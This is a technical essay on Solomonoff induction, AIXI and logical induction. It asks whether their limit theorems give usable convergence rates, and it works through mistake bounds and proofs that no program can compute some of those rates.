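# Guarantees that hold only in the limit: Solomonoff induction, AIXI and logical induction

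## Three idealized systems and the objection to their theorems

Solomonoff induction, AIXI and logical induction are mathematical models of ideal reasoning. Solomonoff induction predicts the next item in a stream of data. AIXI chooses actions in an environment with unknown rules, and logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. None of them is practical software. They define what good prediction, action and mathematical guesswork would look like if computing power were little or no obstacle.

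Most of the theorems about these systems concern their behaviour as time goes to infinity. Critics object that such a theorem doesn't specify when the good behaviour begins, and so gives no information about any finite run.

### Limits and rates

A sequence of numbers tends to a limit if, for any positive tolerance, however small, every term after some point lies within that tolerance of the limit. The following two sequences both tend to 1. The nth term of sequence A is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so its first three terms are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and it passes 0.999 at the tenth. Sequence B is 0 up to and including its Nth term and 1 after that, where N is a fixed number that nobody has stated.

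A and B both tend to 1, but in practice they differ in their convergence rate, a function that gives, for each tolerance, a time after which the error stays below that tolerance. A takes ten steps to reach a tolerance of one in a thousand and twenty to reach one in a million. B's rate is N for every tolerance, which is no use to someone who does not know N. An observer who has seen a million zeros has no reason to call the theorem about B false or to expect a 1 tomorrow.

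A guarantee in the limit is a theorem that a quantity approaches its ideal value as time goes to infinity, with no bound on how long it takes to get close. Every convergent sequence has some rate of convergence. The dispute is over whether anyone can state one, or whether one is at least computable, meaning that a program could calculate it.

### Solomonoff's mixture over programs

Ray Solomonoff published his theory of prediction in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous around 1970, as Sterkenburg recounts in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026). In the theory, bits arrive one at a time, and before each one the predictor must give the probability that it will be a 1. Solomonoff treated every computer program as a hypothesis about where the bits come from and gave shorter programs more weight.

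Comparing programs by length requires first fixing the machine that runs them. A universal machine is a computer that can run every program. Given a description of any other machine and an input, it produces whatever that machine would have produced. For a universal machine U, the Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U produce the object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

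The choice of the universal machine U determines which hypotheses count as simple. Any universal machine can simulate any other using an interpreter of fixed length, so changing the machine shifts all complexities by at most a constant. This is little reassurance because, as Sterkenburg notes, two machines can be chosen to make the difference for a single string as large as one likes. The constant becomes negligible as a share of the total only as the string grows without end.

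Solomonoff's universal prior, M, gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ), so every extra bit halves the weight. For a string x,

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output on U begins with x.

Strictly, the sum counts each program only up to the last bit that U needs to read. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes the same quantity as the probability that U's output begins with x when its input is a series of fair coin tosses. The shortest program for x contributes 2^(−K(x)) to the sum, so simple strings have high values of M. The predicted probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x).

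Suppose the bits so far are 0101010101. The sum now includes only programs whose output begins with these bits. Among them, a program that prints 01 forever is shorter than one that prints 01 five times and then only ones, because the second must also encode the number five. For any reasonable choice of U, M therefore assigns a higher probability to 0 than to 1 as the next bit.

No program can compute these predictions. Sterkenburg shows why with a simplified version of an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1963. Suppose a program did compute a predictor that, like M, eventually gets every computable sequence right. Another program could then generate a sequence by calculating the predictor's probabilities at each step and writing down a bit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. This sequence is computable because a program generated it, but the predictor never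 gives the correct next bit a probability above one half.

A program can only approximate M(x). As it runs more hypotheses for longer, its running total climbs towards the true value. But a prediction is a ratio of two such totals, which may rise and fall along the way, and nothing shows when it is close to its true value. Anyone who wanted to use M would therefore have to stop the calculation somewhere. Sterkenburg points out that if a computer could follow the stopping rule, the resulting predictor is computable and so lacks the universal reliability that made M attractive. Solomonoff's theory thus depends on a limit both in its theorems about long sequences and in the calculation of each prediction.

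### AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), to extend Solomonoff's approach from prediction to action. In each cycle the agent performs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards up to some horizon. If the environment's rules were known, the agent could calculate the best actions. For unknown rules, Hutter applies Solomonoff's method for sequences to environments, so every program q that could generate the environment's responses is a hypothesis with weight 2^(−ℓ(q)).

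At the start of a cycle the agent discards every program that would not have produced the observations and rewards it has received so far. Then it considers policies, a policy p being a complete plan for how to respond to whatever happens. For each policy and each surviving program it works out V(p, q), the total reward that p would collect from q between now and the horizon. It takes the next action of the policy with the highest score, where the score of p is

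Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q), summed over the surviving programs q.

In a toy case, one cycle remains and only two programs fit the history so far. Under the first, which is 20 bits long, only the left lever gives a reward, of 1. Under the second, which is 22 bits long, only the right lever gives a reward, of 3. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the left lever scores 4, the right lever scores 3, and AIXI pulls the left. If the reward on the right were 5, AIXI would pull the right lever, even though the program that rewards it is less probable. When more cycles remain, AIXI may, by the same calculation, pull a lever just to find out which program is correct.

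AIXI is uncomputable because it plans with a Solomonoff-style mixture. Hutter also constructed a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length l and running time t. Its computing time is of the order t·2^l, so each additional bit of permitted length doubles that time. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, calls the AIXI framework a "formal asymptotic limit of machine intelligence" and describes the algorithms that approach AIXI from below as still impractical.

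According to the same report, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, each weighted by the prior. This nearly restates how AIXI chooses its actions. It doesn't establish how well AIXI does in the particular environment it is in, where another agent may do better.

### A market in sentences

Solomonoff's theory assumes away uncertainty about mathematical facts. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of the digit of π in position 10^100. Most people would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about one tenth, although the digit is a fixed mathematical fact. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. The true statement about that digit follows from the axioms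 of arithmetic, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of it as of 1+1=2.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and three colleagues, all at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *Logical Induction* (2016) to describe what probabilities are reasonable for sentences that someone has not had time to prove or disprove. The paper treats probabilities as prices. It defines a market as a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, one for each day, in which every sentence of a formal language has a price between 0 and 1. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%.

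A deductive process slowly supplies the market with newly proved theorems, day by day. Formally, it is a sequence of growing finite sets of sentences, D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

A trader is a betting strategy that issues orders each day to buy and sell sentences at the posted prices. The orders may depend on all prices up to and including that day's, but they must vary continuously with those prices. Otherwise there could be no price at which trading stops. For example, the sentence "this sentence's price is below 50 cents" is true and worth buying at any price below 50 cents, and false and worth selling at any other price. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price. If its orders change continuously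 instead, there must be a price at which it neither buys nor sells.

The simplest way for a trader to profit is to find an underpriced theorem. Suppose the market charges 50 cents for "1+1=2" every day, forever, and a trader buys one share each day. Let t be the day on which the deductive process first lists the sentence. Until then, the trader could in principle lose everything it has paid, which is at most 50t cents. From day t on, every share is certainly worth a dollar, so after n days the trader is ahead by 50n cents. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader exploits a market if it makes unbounded profit while risking only a bounded loss, as this trader does.

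The exact definition measures a trader's net worth in every "world", meaning every assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent, under propositional logic, with the theorems listed so far. The trader exploits the market if these valuations, taken over all days and all such worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The definition uses worlds because some profits don't require a proof of any sentence the trader holds. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents spends five dollars. Once the process lists "φ or ψ", the holding is worth at least ten dollars in every remaining world.

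The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploit the market, where "efficiently" means that the trader's orders for day n can be computed in time polynomial in n. A market that meets the criterion is called a logical inductor. Unlike M and AIXI, a logical inductor can be computed, and Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm for one. Each day the algorithm adds one more trader from a list of all efficient traders. It gives the traders budgets, scales down those later in the list, and combines their orders into those of a single firm. Then it searches by brute force for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. The firm's total gain therefore stays below a dollar, and since the firm would exploit any market that one of its members could exploit, no member exploits this one. The design deliberately resembles Solomonoff induction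 in giving weights to programs, though here the programs bet instead of predicting bits. The search makes the algorithm too slow for practical use, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their account of logical uncertainty "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### The objection

The criterion sets no limit on how long a market may get a price wrong. If the market had charged 50 cents for "1+1=2" for a billion days and a dollar from then on, the trader's profit would have stopped at half a billion dollars. Because that profit is bounded, it would not count as exploitation.

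An Alignment Forum discussion titled *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* objects that an efficient approximation to logical induction might finish each step in reasonable time but "will not be able to complete enough steps to give you accurate ...". It compares this to a procedure whose majority vote over many runs would probably be correct, but which nobody could ever run often enough. Taking the probabilities at some very large finite step seriously would require "effective asymptotic results", meaning limits that come with a rate someone can calculate. A commenter identified only as IAFF User 240 argues that the definition of logical induction is too weak to pick out algorithms with good properties at finite times.

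Garrabrant and colleagues give an example that shows how little a bare limit can require. A reasoner assigns probability 0 to every sentence, searches through all possible proofs one after another, and raises a sentence to probability 1 when it finds that sentence's proof. This reasoner has no judgement, yet its probability for each theorem tends to 1, as an ideal reasoner's should. Garrabrant and colleagues also point out that a reasoner could be certain of two contradictory claims about a program's output until it finishes running the program, and still have consistent beliefs in the limit. They use such cases to argue for demanding more than good limiting behaviour. A critic can agree and reply that the stronger properties they go on to prove also hold only from some unspecified day onward.

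*Logical Induction* lists among the "clear drawbacks" of its algorithm that the algorithm's properties hold "either asymptotically (with poor convergence bounds) or in the limit". The paper also acknowledges room to disagree about how well the algorithm meets some of its aims, because it meets them only asymptotically or with errors that shrink slowly.

The same objection applies to Solomonoff's and Hutter's systems, which also have long-run guarantees, but "no bounds" means something different for each of the three systems. Solomonoff induction has a bound on its total error over all time, but the bound doesn't show when the errors will occur. For logical induction, the lack of bounds is partly unavoidable, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every theorem, how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of it. For AIXI, even the guarantee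 in the limit can fail. The hope was that AIXI would be asymptotically optimal, meaning that its expected future reward would approach the best attainable from its situation at the time. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that a badly chosen universal prior can keep AIXI from ever converging to optimal action. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) cites a 2011 theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, achieves a strong form of asymptotic optimality once the permitted shortfall is small.

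## A bound on how many errors, with no dates: Solomonoff induction

If a program could have generated the data, the total error of the universal prior M over all time is finite, and the program's length sets an upper limit on that total. So the objection that limit theorems come without bounds, taken literally, is false for Solomonoff induction.

### Dominance

A source is a rule μ that gives, for every finite string x, the probability μ(x) that the data begin with x. For a fair coin, μ(x) is 2^(−n) for each string of n bits. A deterministic source produces one infinite sequence, so μ(x) is 1 for every beginning of that sequence and 0 for all other strings. A source is computable if some program calculates μ(x), and K(μ) is the length of the shortest such program.

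The bounds on M's errors all rest on one inequality, known as dominance, which holds for every computable source μ and every string x:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x).

This holds because M(x) is the probability that a universal machine U, given a series of fair coin tosses as input, produces output beginning with x. With probability 2^(−K(μ)), the first tosses spell out the shortest program for μ. The machine then uses the remaining tosses to draw a sequence from μ, which begins with x with probability μ(x). All other programs can only add to M(x). The inequality holds only up to a constant factor that depends on U, as *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) makes explicit, and the figures below for random sources omit this factor. A deterministic source needs no such factor, because a K-bit program that prints the sequence contributes 2^(−K) by itself to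 M(x) for every beginning x.

To get from dominance to errors, one needs a way of scoring predictions. Under log loss, a predictor that gave probability p to the bit that then arrived loses −log₂ p bits. A probability of one half costs one bit, a probability of one quarter costs two, and certainty in the right answer costs nothing. Over many rounds the losses add up to −log₂ of the product of all the probabilities. For M each of these probabilities is a ratio such as M(x1)/M(x), so in the product everything cancels except M of the whole string. M's total loss on x is therefore −log₂ M(x), and by the same reasoning a predictor that knew the source would lose −log₂ μ(x). Taking logarithms in the dominance inequality gives

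−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ).

So M loses at most K(μ) bits more than a predictor that used μ from the start. This bound holds after every round, not just in the limit. As Sterkenburg emphasizes, it also holds on every sequence, whether or not μ produced the data.

### A sequence with a program of 1000 bits

Suppose the data are a fixed infinite sequence and the shortest program that prints it has 1000 bits. A predictor that knew the sequence would lose nothing, so M can lose at most 1000 bits in total. Each round in which M gives the true next bit a probability below one half adds more than one bit to the loss, so there can be at most 1000 such rounds. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the same argument in terms of halving. The probability M assigns to the true sequence so far starts at 1, every wrong guess at least halves it, and it can never fall below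 2^(−1000).

The same division works for any other threshold. A round in which the true bit gets a probability of 0.9 or less adds at least 0.152 bits to the total log loss, so at most 6,578 such rounds can occur. For a probability of 0.99 or less, the limit rises to 68,967. A severe error, such as giving the true bit a probability of one in a million, adds almost 20 bits and can happen at most 50 times.

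In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) adds up the errors themselves, where the error in a round is 1 − p and p is the predicted probability of the true bit. Since 1 − p is at most −ln p, the errors over all time sum to at most K · ln 2. For K = 1000, that is about 693.

This kind of result is a mistake bound, which limits the total number or total size of errors over all time but not when they occur. In the example, it implies that M's average error over the first n rounds is at most 693/n, which is less than 0.0007 for a million rounds. Anyone who knows that K is at most 1000 can calculate this limit in advance, and it applies to every sequence with a program that short. For fewer than 693 rounds, though, the limit is above 1 and carries no information.

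### Random sources

With a random source even a predictor that knows μ makes mistakes, so the question becomes how far M's probabilities are from the true ones. Solomonoff answered it in 1978. Let dₜ be the difference between the probabilities that M and μ give to a 0 in round t, after the same past data. In the form in which Hutter's 2003 paper states the theorem,

Σ E[dₜ²] ≤ ½ · ln 2 · K(μ) + a constant,

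where the sum runs over all rounds and E is the average over the sequences that μ might produce. The factor ½ · ln 2 is about 0.35. (In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) have ln 2 instead, because they add the squared error for a 1 to the squared error for a 0.)

The theorem follows from the bound on log loss. The extra loss of K(μ) bits is K(μ) · ln 2 in natural logarithms. By a standard inequality of information theory, the average extra loss in any round from using the wrong probabilities is at least 2dₜ². Dividing by two gives Solomonoff's constant. A small technical obstacle is that some programs print x and then stop, so M's probabilities for the two possible next bits add up to slightly less than 1. Hutter removes this obstacle in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* by rescaling the probabilities. Rescaling can only raise M's values,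 so dominance still holds.

For a source with K = 1000, the squared differences add up to at most about 347 on average. Each round in which M's probability is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to that sum, so there can be at most about 34,700 such rounds on average. Hutter's 2007 paper shows that much larger totals are unlikely. It uses a slightly different distance between the two predictions, the squared Hellinger distance, which is never smaller than dₜ². The probability that these distances add up to more than K · ln 2 + c is at most e^(−c/2). With c = 20, M is off by more than 0.1 in fewer than about 71,300 rounds, except with a probability of at most about one in 22,000.

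Solomonoff's theorem has a gap if one wants to count wrong guesses. Suppose a predictor that knows the source has an error probability of about 1/n² in round n, while M's is about 1/n. The squared differences have a finite sum, as the theorem demands. But the first predictor makes a finite number of errors on average and M an infinite number. Hutter's error bounds show that this can't happen. Let each predictor guess 0 or 1 at random, with the probabilities it has calculated. If the informed predictor makes E errors on average in the first n rounds, then M makes fewer than

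E + H + √(2EH),

where H is at most K(μ) · ln 2 plus a constant. For K = 1000 and a million unavoidable errors, M adds about 38,000, or 4%. For a trillion unavoidable errors it adds about 37 million, or 0.004%. The excess can keep growing, but as a share of the total it disappears.

Leike considers predictors that always guess the likelier bit instead of guessing at random. For these, M's excess can grow without limit only if the true probabilities come arbitrarily close to one half. If they always differ from one half by at least ε, M's excess over all time is at most K · ln 2/ε. For example, if a source has complexity 1000 and its likelier bit always has a probability of at least 0.6, M makes at most about 6,900 extra errors on average, however long the run. When the odds are nearly even, M may guess the less likely bit more often, but each such guess is only slightly more likely to be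 wrong than a guess of the likelier bit.

### Errors without dates

After defining the kind of convergence that Solomonoff's theorem provides, Hutter's 2003 paper adds: "Nothing can be said for which t these deviations occur." Sequence B of the opening section, which is 0 up to position 10^100 and 1 from then on, is an extreme case when it is the data to be predicted. Although 10^100 is enormous, it can be written briefly, so the sequence has a short program. Suppose the shortest program on U for endless zeros has 60 bits and the switch adds 40. Then K is 100, and the predictor can give the true bit a probability below one half in at most 100 rounds, however long it runs.

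The data are zeros for the first 10^100 rounds, and after a few early errors M gives 0 a probability close to 1. When the first 1 arrives, programs that print endless zeros outweigh those that switch at this point by a factor of roughly 2^40. M therefore gives the true bit a probability of about one in a trillion and loses about 40 bits in a single round. It may lose a few more bits before the data rule out programs that print one or two 1s and then return to 0. The total loss stays within the bound of 100 bits. The bound would be nearly the same if the switch came at position 10^(10^100), since a program needs only a few more symbols to express that number.

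The first 10^100 bits of this sequence are all zeros, just as they would be if the zeros never ended. An observer who knew that K is at most 100, and that M had so far lost fewer than 60 bits, could conclude that the bound leaves room for further errors. But K is only an upper limit on the loss, and M's total loss may never reach it. If the sequence is endless zeros, no serious error follows.

A bound that takes account of the data so far might seem to help. Rathmanner and Hutter give one for the errors still to come after n bits x. The expected total, again in squared Hellinger distance, is at most

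(K(μ|x) + K(n)) · ln 2 + a constant,

where K(μ|x) is the length of the shortest program for μ when the machine can also read x. Their example is a source that repeats the same complicated image forever. If the image takes a million bits to describe, the bound at the start is of the order of a million. After one full copy, a program for the source need only contain the instruction to repeat what it has read, and the bound on future errors collapses.

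In the switching sequence there is no such collapse. The zeros contain no hint of the switch, and a program that is given n and can predict the rest of the sequence can be used to compute where the switch is. So K(μ|x) and K(n) together can't come to much less than the 40 bits that describe the switching point, however many zeros have appeared. Rathmanner and Hutter connect this with Hume's point that induction assumes the future will be like the past. Their bound holds without that assumption, but it includes a term for how much the future differs from the past, and the size of that term can't be known from the past alone.

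### Fast in total, slow at worst

Rathmanner and Hutter call M's convergence rapid because, in a computable sequence, the error is below 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of rounds t. This follows because the sum of the errors is finite. Let r be the total error after round T. Between T and 2T, every round that breaks the 1/t rule has an error of at least 1/(2T), so there are at most 2T · r such rounds, which is a share of at most 2r. As T grows, r goes to zero, and so does the share. But nobody has said how soon r becomes small. In the switching sequence, r is still close to 1 or more just before position 10^100. The claim about fractions therefore holds only in the limit, and Rathmanner and Hutter go too far when they infer fast convergence in practice for sequences that aren't too complex.

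A guarantee for "all but a vanishing fraction" of rounds also doesn't limit how slowly the error shrinks. Hutter's 2003 paper corrects a claim in Li and Vitányi's standard textbook that the expected squared error falls faster than 1/t. That would follow if the error never rose, but it can rise. A predictor could have an error of 1/k² in round 2^k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no error in any other round. Its errors add up to less than 1.65, yet in round 2^20 its error is 1/400, while 1/t is about one in a million. Moving these errors to much later rounds leaves their sum unchanged, so the largest error still to come can shrink arbitrarily slowly.

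M's errors behave this way. For a computable sequence, Rathmanner and Hutter give upper and lower bounds, proved in Hutter's 2007 paper, on the probability M assigns to a wrong bit at position n. Both bounds are 2^(−K(n)), up to factors that depend on the sequence but not on n, where K(n) is the complexity of the number n itself. The lower bound comes from programs that print the sequence correctly up to position n − 1 and then print the wrong bit. Such a program has to contain a description of n, so if n has a short description, the program can be short and have a lot of weight.

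M's error therefore jumps up at simple positions. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that M gives a 0 a higher probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093 ones, though both probabilities are tiny. The contrast is greater with larger numbers. A typical number about the size of 10^100 has a complexity of at least about 330 bits, because there are about 2^332 numbers up to that size and too few shorter programs to describe them all. If 10^100 has a complexity of 40 bits, a wrong bit there is about 2^290 times as probable as at a typical position nearby.

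These jumps make it impossible to calculate when the error has become small for good. Suppose a program could calculate, for every k, a position f(k) from which the error stays below 2^(−k). The program and k would then be enough to describe f(k). Describing k takes about 2 · log₂ k bits, so K(f(k)) is at most that plus a constant, and the probability of a wrong bit at position f(k) is at least some constant divided by k². For large k, this is far more than 2^(−k), because 2^k grows much faster than k². So no such program exists, even for a sequence of all ones.

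Leike compares the two results in a remark headed "Converging Fast and Slow". Convergence is fast in that the total number of errors is at most about 1.4 times the length of a program for the sequence (the halving argument improves this to the length itself), and slow in that the probability of the true bit approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function. The largest error from round t onwards shrinks this slowly, but in most rounds the error is much smaller. As printed, the remark applies the slow lower bound to the error in every round, which can't be right, because errors of that size in every round would have an infinite sum.

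The critics' objection therefore holds for serious errors still to come, but not for average error. Given a limit on K, the average error can be bounded for any finite run. The mistake bound can't rule out a serious error later, though, and the slow lower bound shows that this limitation comes from M itself, not from a weakness in the proofs.

### Random sequences on which M fails

For a random source, M's probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1. Convergence can still fail on some sequences, including ones that look typical of the source. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for a source if it passes every test of randomness that a program could carry out, such as having the right long-run frequencies. Hutter and Muchnik proved in 2007 that for some choices of M, convergence fails on some Martin-Löf random sequences, even when the source is a fair coin.

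Saarinen (2025) goes through the construction in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*. It builds a sequence bit by bit, appending a 0 if M gives the resulting string no more probability than a fair coin would, and a 1 otherwise. M never gives a beginning of this sequence a higher probability than the coin does, which is enough to make the sequence random. The construction then uses approximations to the sequence to build a betting scheme whose capital along the sequence takes the values 1 and one half infinitely often. Adding this scheme to M as another hypothesis produces a second universal prior, and the predictions of at least one of the two priors do not converge to one half. Lattimore and Hutter later showed that every universal mixture fails on some random sequence. Saarinen extends the results to other computable sources whose next-bit probabilities are bounded away from 0 and 1.

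The bounds on expected error hold despite this failure, because a fair coin has probability zero of producing a sequence on which M fails. The bound on log loss also holds, because it applies to every sequence. On a random sequence, M can't do much better than the true source either, so their total losses never differ by more than a fixed amount. M's probabilities keep moving away from one half, but M recovers in some rounds what it loses in others. Hutter and Muchnik's *On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences* also constructs a predictor that does converge on all random sequences, though it is not universal.

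### Sources without a known K

The mistake bound requires a computable source. Putnam's construction, applied to M itself, yields a sequence on which M loses at least one bit in every round, but no program can generate that sequence, so the theorem doesn't apply. Milder departures from computability cause smaller losses. Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability that no program can calculate. Rathmanner and Hutter compare M with a simple computable predictor that averages over all possible biases, and show that M's expected loss exceeds that predictor's by at most a constant. Over n tosses, the averaging predictor loses only about ½ · log₂ n bits more than a predictor given the true bias. After a million tosses, M's expected extra loss is therefore about 10 bits plus a constant. This total has no upper limit as the tosses continue, but the average per toss goes to zero.

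K(μ) is uncomputable even when the source μ is computable. If a program could calculate complexities, a short program could search for the first string with a complexity above a million bits and print it. That string would then have a short program, which contradicts its high complexity. Any known program for a source gives an upper bound on K, but, as Leike notes, there may always be a shorter program, and no general method finds the shortest. The value of K also depends on the universal machine. The bounds apply to M itself, not to the computable approximations that anyone could run.

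People who could calculate the bound for a particular source mostly don't need it, because they have a program for the source and can use it to make the predictions. Someone who has only data can't derive any upper limit on K from them, because every finite string is also the beginning of sequences whose shortest programs are arbitrarily long. The guarantee is therefore conditional. If a deterministic source has a program of at most 1000 bits, M's average error over a million rounds is at most 0.0007. If a random source has such a program, a predictor that knew the source would save at most 1000 bits, plus a constant, compared with M over any number of rounds.

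## Rates that no program can compute

A convergence rate may be missing because nobody has worked it out, in which case a better proof could supply it. It may also exist as a mathematical function that no program can compute. The slow lower bound on M's largest remaining error is one example, and the rate at which a logical inductor's prices converge is another.

The proof-searching reasoner from the opening section, which gives every sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof, shows where the difficulty comes from. If it checks all proofs of at most n characters on day n, its probability for a theorem becomes correct on the day whose number equals the length of the theorem's shortest proof. For Peano arithmetic, or any other consistent theory that can represent computable functions, no program can calculate for every sentence a length within which a proof must appear if one exists. This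 is true even if the length can be a large overestimate, because the program could still decide which sentences are theorems by checking every text up to that length, and no program can decide this for these theories.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the time at which a logical inductor's prices settle is no more predictable than the time at which proofs turn up, even though the inductor often gives a theorem a high price long before its proof is found.

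### Deciding provability with a rate

Let f be a function that takes a sentence φ and a tolerance ε and returns a day. If φ is provable, its price must be above 1 − ε on every day after f(φ, ε). If φ is unprovable, f may return any day. The proposition states that no program computes such an f.

The proof assumes that some program does compute f, and uses it to decide whether an arbitrary sentence φ is provable. Two searches run side by side. The first goes through all possible proofs and stops if it finds a proof of φ. The second goes through all pairs of positive whole numbers b and n and stops if it finds a pair with

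n > f(φ, 1/b) and Pₙ(φ) ≤ 1 − 1/b.

In such a pair, the price of φ is too low on a day by which the price of a provable sentence would have risen permanently. A program can carry out both searches because the market's prices are computable and we assume f is too.

If φ is provable, the first search eventually finds a proof. The second never stops, because the definition of f rules out every pair it is looking for. If φ is not provable, the first search never stops, so the second has to. The proof that it does uses a separate theorem, which Garrabrant and colleagues call non-dogmatism: the limiting price of an unprovable sentence is strictly below 1. For example, if the price of φ tends to 0.97, we can choose b = 50, which makes 1 − 1/b equal to 0.98. The price stays below 0.98 from some day on, and the second search stops when it finds such a day after f(φ, 1/50). One of the two searches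 therefore always stops, and which one stops shows whether φ is provable. Since no program can decide provability, no program computes f.

The argument fails without non-dogmatism. If the price of an unprovable sentence converged to 1, it might already be above 1 − 1/b by day f(φ, 1/b) for every b, and the second search would never end. A market that priced every sentence at 1, true or false, would have the simplest possible rate, since f could always return 0.

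Non-dogmatism holds because a trader could exploit any market that violated it. Suppose φ is unprovable but its price tends to 1 all the same. The trader sells one share when the price rises above 50 cents, another above 75 cents, another above 87.5 cents and so on, halving the distance to a dollar each time. A share sold at 75 cents can cost the trader at most 25 cents, because it will never be worth more than a dollar. All the possible losses together come to no more than a dollar. But since φ has no proof, there is always a world, consistent with the theorems listed so far, in which φ is false and the trader keeps everything it received. In such worlds its gains grow by at least 50 cents with every sale, without end. (Garrabrant and colleagues describe the mirror image, a trader that buys as a price sinks towards 0, and their full proof smooths out its abrupt orders.)

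The gap between the limiting price and 1 may be tiny. In general, it is only guaranteed to be at least C · 2^(−κ), where C is a fixed positive constant and κ is a version of the Kolmogorov complexity of φ. For a sentence with κ = 100, this allows a limiting price within about C · 10^(−30) of 1, so a very high price does not show that φ has a proof.

The proposition also rules out loose upper bounds, since f need not return the earliest day that works. Let f(φ, ε) be a tower of exponentials, 2^(2^(2^…)), with one level for every character of φ and 1/ε further levels. Some theorem still has too low a price after that day. There are infinitely many such theorems, because a program could store corrections for any finite number of them.

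### Days and computing time

The proposition is stated in days, and a day can contain any amount of computation. Garrabrant and colleagues expect that the more a logical inductor computes each day, the fewer days its prices may need to approach their limits. They leave the details of this trade-off as an open problem. They give no definite running time even for their own algorithm, because that time depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational numbers.

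A faster rate per day may mean very little. If we keep only a logical inductor's price lists for days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the deductive process skips the same days, the result is still a logical inductor, because any trader that exploited it could exploit the original by trading only on those days. Its price list for day 20 is the original's for day 1,048,576, and producing it takes all the computation that leads up to that day in the original.

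The proposition applies to every logical inductor with computable prices, however much computation it uses per day. It also holds when the rate is measured in computing steps instead of days. Each day takes at least one step, so a computable bound on steps would also be a computable bound on days.

### Prices that run ahead of proofs

Besides describing the limiting price of each sentence, the paper makes many claims about sequences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … in which a program can write down φₙ in time polynomial in n. These sentences may be very hard to prove even if they are easy to write down. Garrabrant and colleagues prove, in a theorem they call provability induction, that the price of φₙ on day n tends to 1 if every sentence in such a sequence is provable and to 0 if every sentence is refutable.

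"Logical Induction" gives the example of a program, prg, whose running time grows quickly with its input n. Its output is always 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms don't prove this for all n at once. Let φₙ state that prg outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. Each φₙ has a proof, because one can run prg on n and record the steps. Suppose the deductive process reaches that proof on day 2ⁿ, so that the proof of φ₅₀ arrives after more than a quadrillion days. Provability induction still implies that the price of φₙ on day n approaches a dollar as n grows. If the price of φ₅₀ is within a cent of a dollar on day 50, the market is about 2^50 days ahead of the proof.

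By a related theorem, the prices on day n of "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2" add up to nearly a dollar for large n, even if nobody can yet tell which output is right. But the general statement that prg outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input has no proof, so by non-dogmatism its limiting price is below a dollar, however close to a dollar the price of each new case gets.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe this kind of learning as "timely". By their definition, a market assigns the probabilities pₙ to the sentences φₙ in a timely manner if for every ε > 0 there is a day N such that

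|Pₙ(φₙ) − pₙ| < ε for all n > N.

"Timely" here means that the nth sentence has a suitable price by day n, without waiting for its proof. N can still be large. The paper says that there are "no requirements on how large N gets" and that convergence may take a very long time.

The proof of provability induction suggests how long the market can underprice provable sentences. A trader waits for a day a on which φₐ costs less than 1 − ε, buys a share, and holds it until the proof of φₐ appears before looking for another bargain. Each purchase gains at least ε, and the trader never risks more than its initial dollar. If bargains kept appearing, the trader would exploit the market, so the bargains must eventually stop. But suppose the proof of φₙ arrives on day 2ⁿ. A trader that buys on day 2 has to wait until day 4 for its second purchase, day 16 for its third and day 65,536 for its fourth. The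 fifth can't come before day 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that they chose this trader to make the proof easy and that a cleverer one could profit sooner, but they don't say how much sooner.

"Logical Induction" also points out that pricing one new sentence per day is an arbitrary standard. If a program can quickly list a sequence of theorems, another can quickly list every second one, so the market eventually keeps up with two sentences a day. By the same reasoning, it eventually gives the sentence in position n² a high price by day n. Each faster schedule has its own unknown N.

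The price of the nth sentence on day n need not be close to 0 or 1. Let the nth sentence be the claim that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the digit's position grows so fast with n that nobody can calculate the digit by day n. Each sentence's price still converges to 0 or 1, because a long enough calculation settles it. But if no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a subsequence in which the frequency of sevens differs from one in ten, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 0.1.

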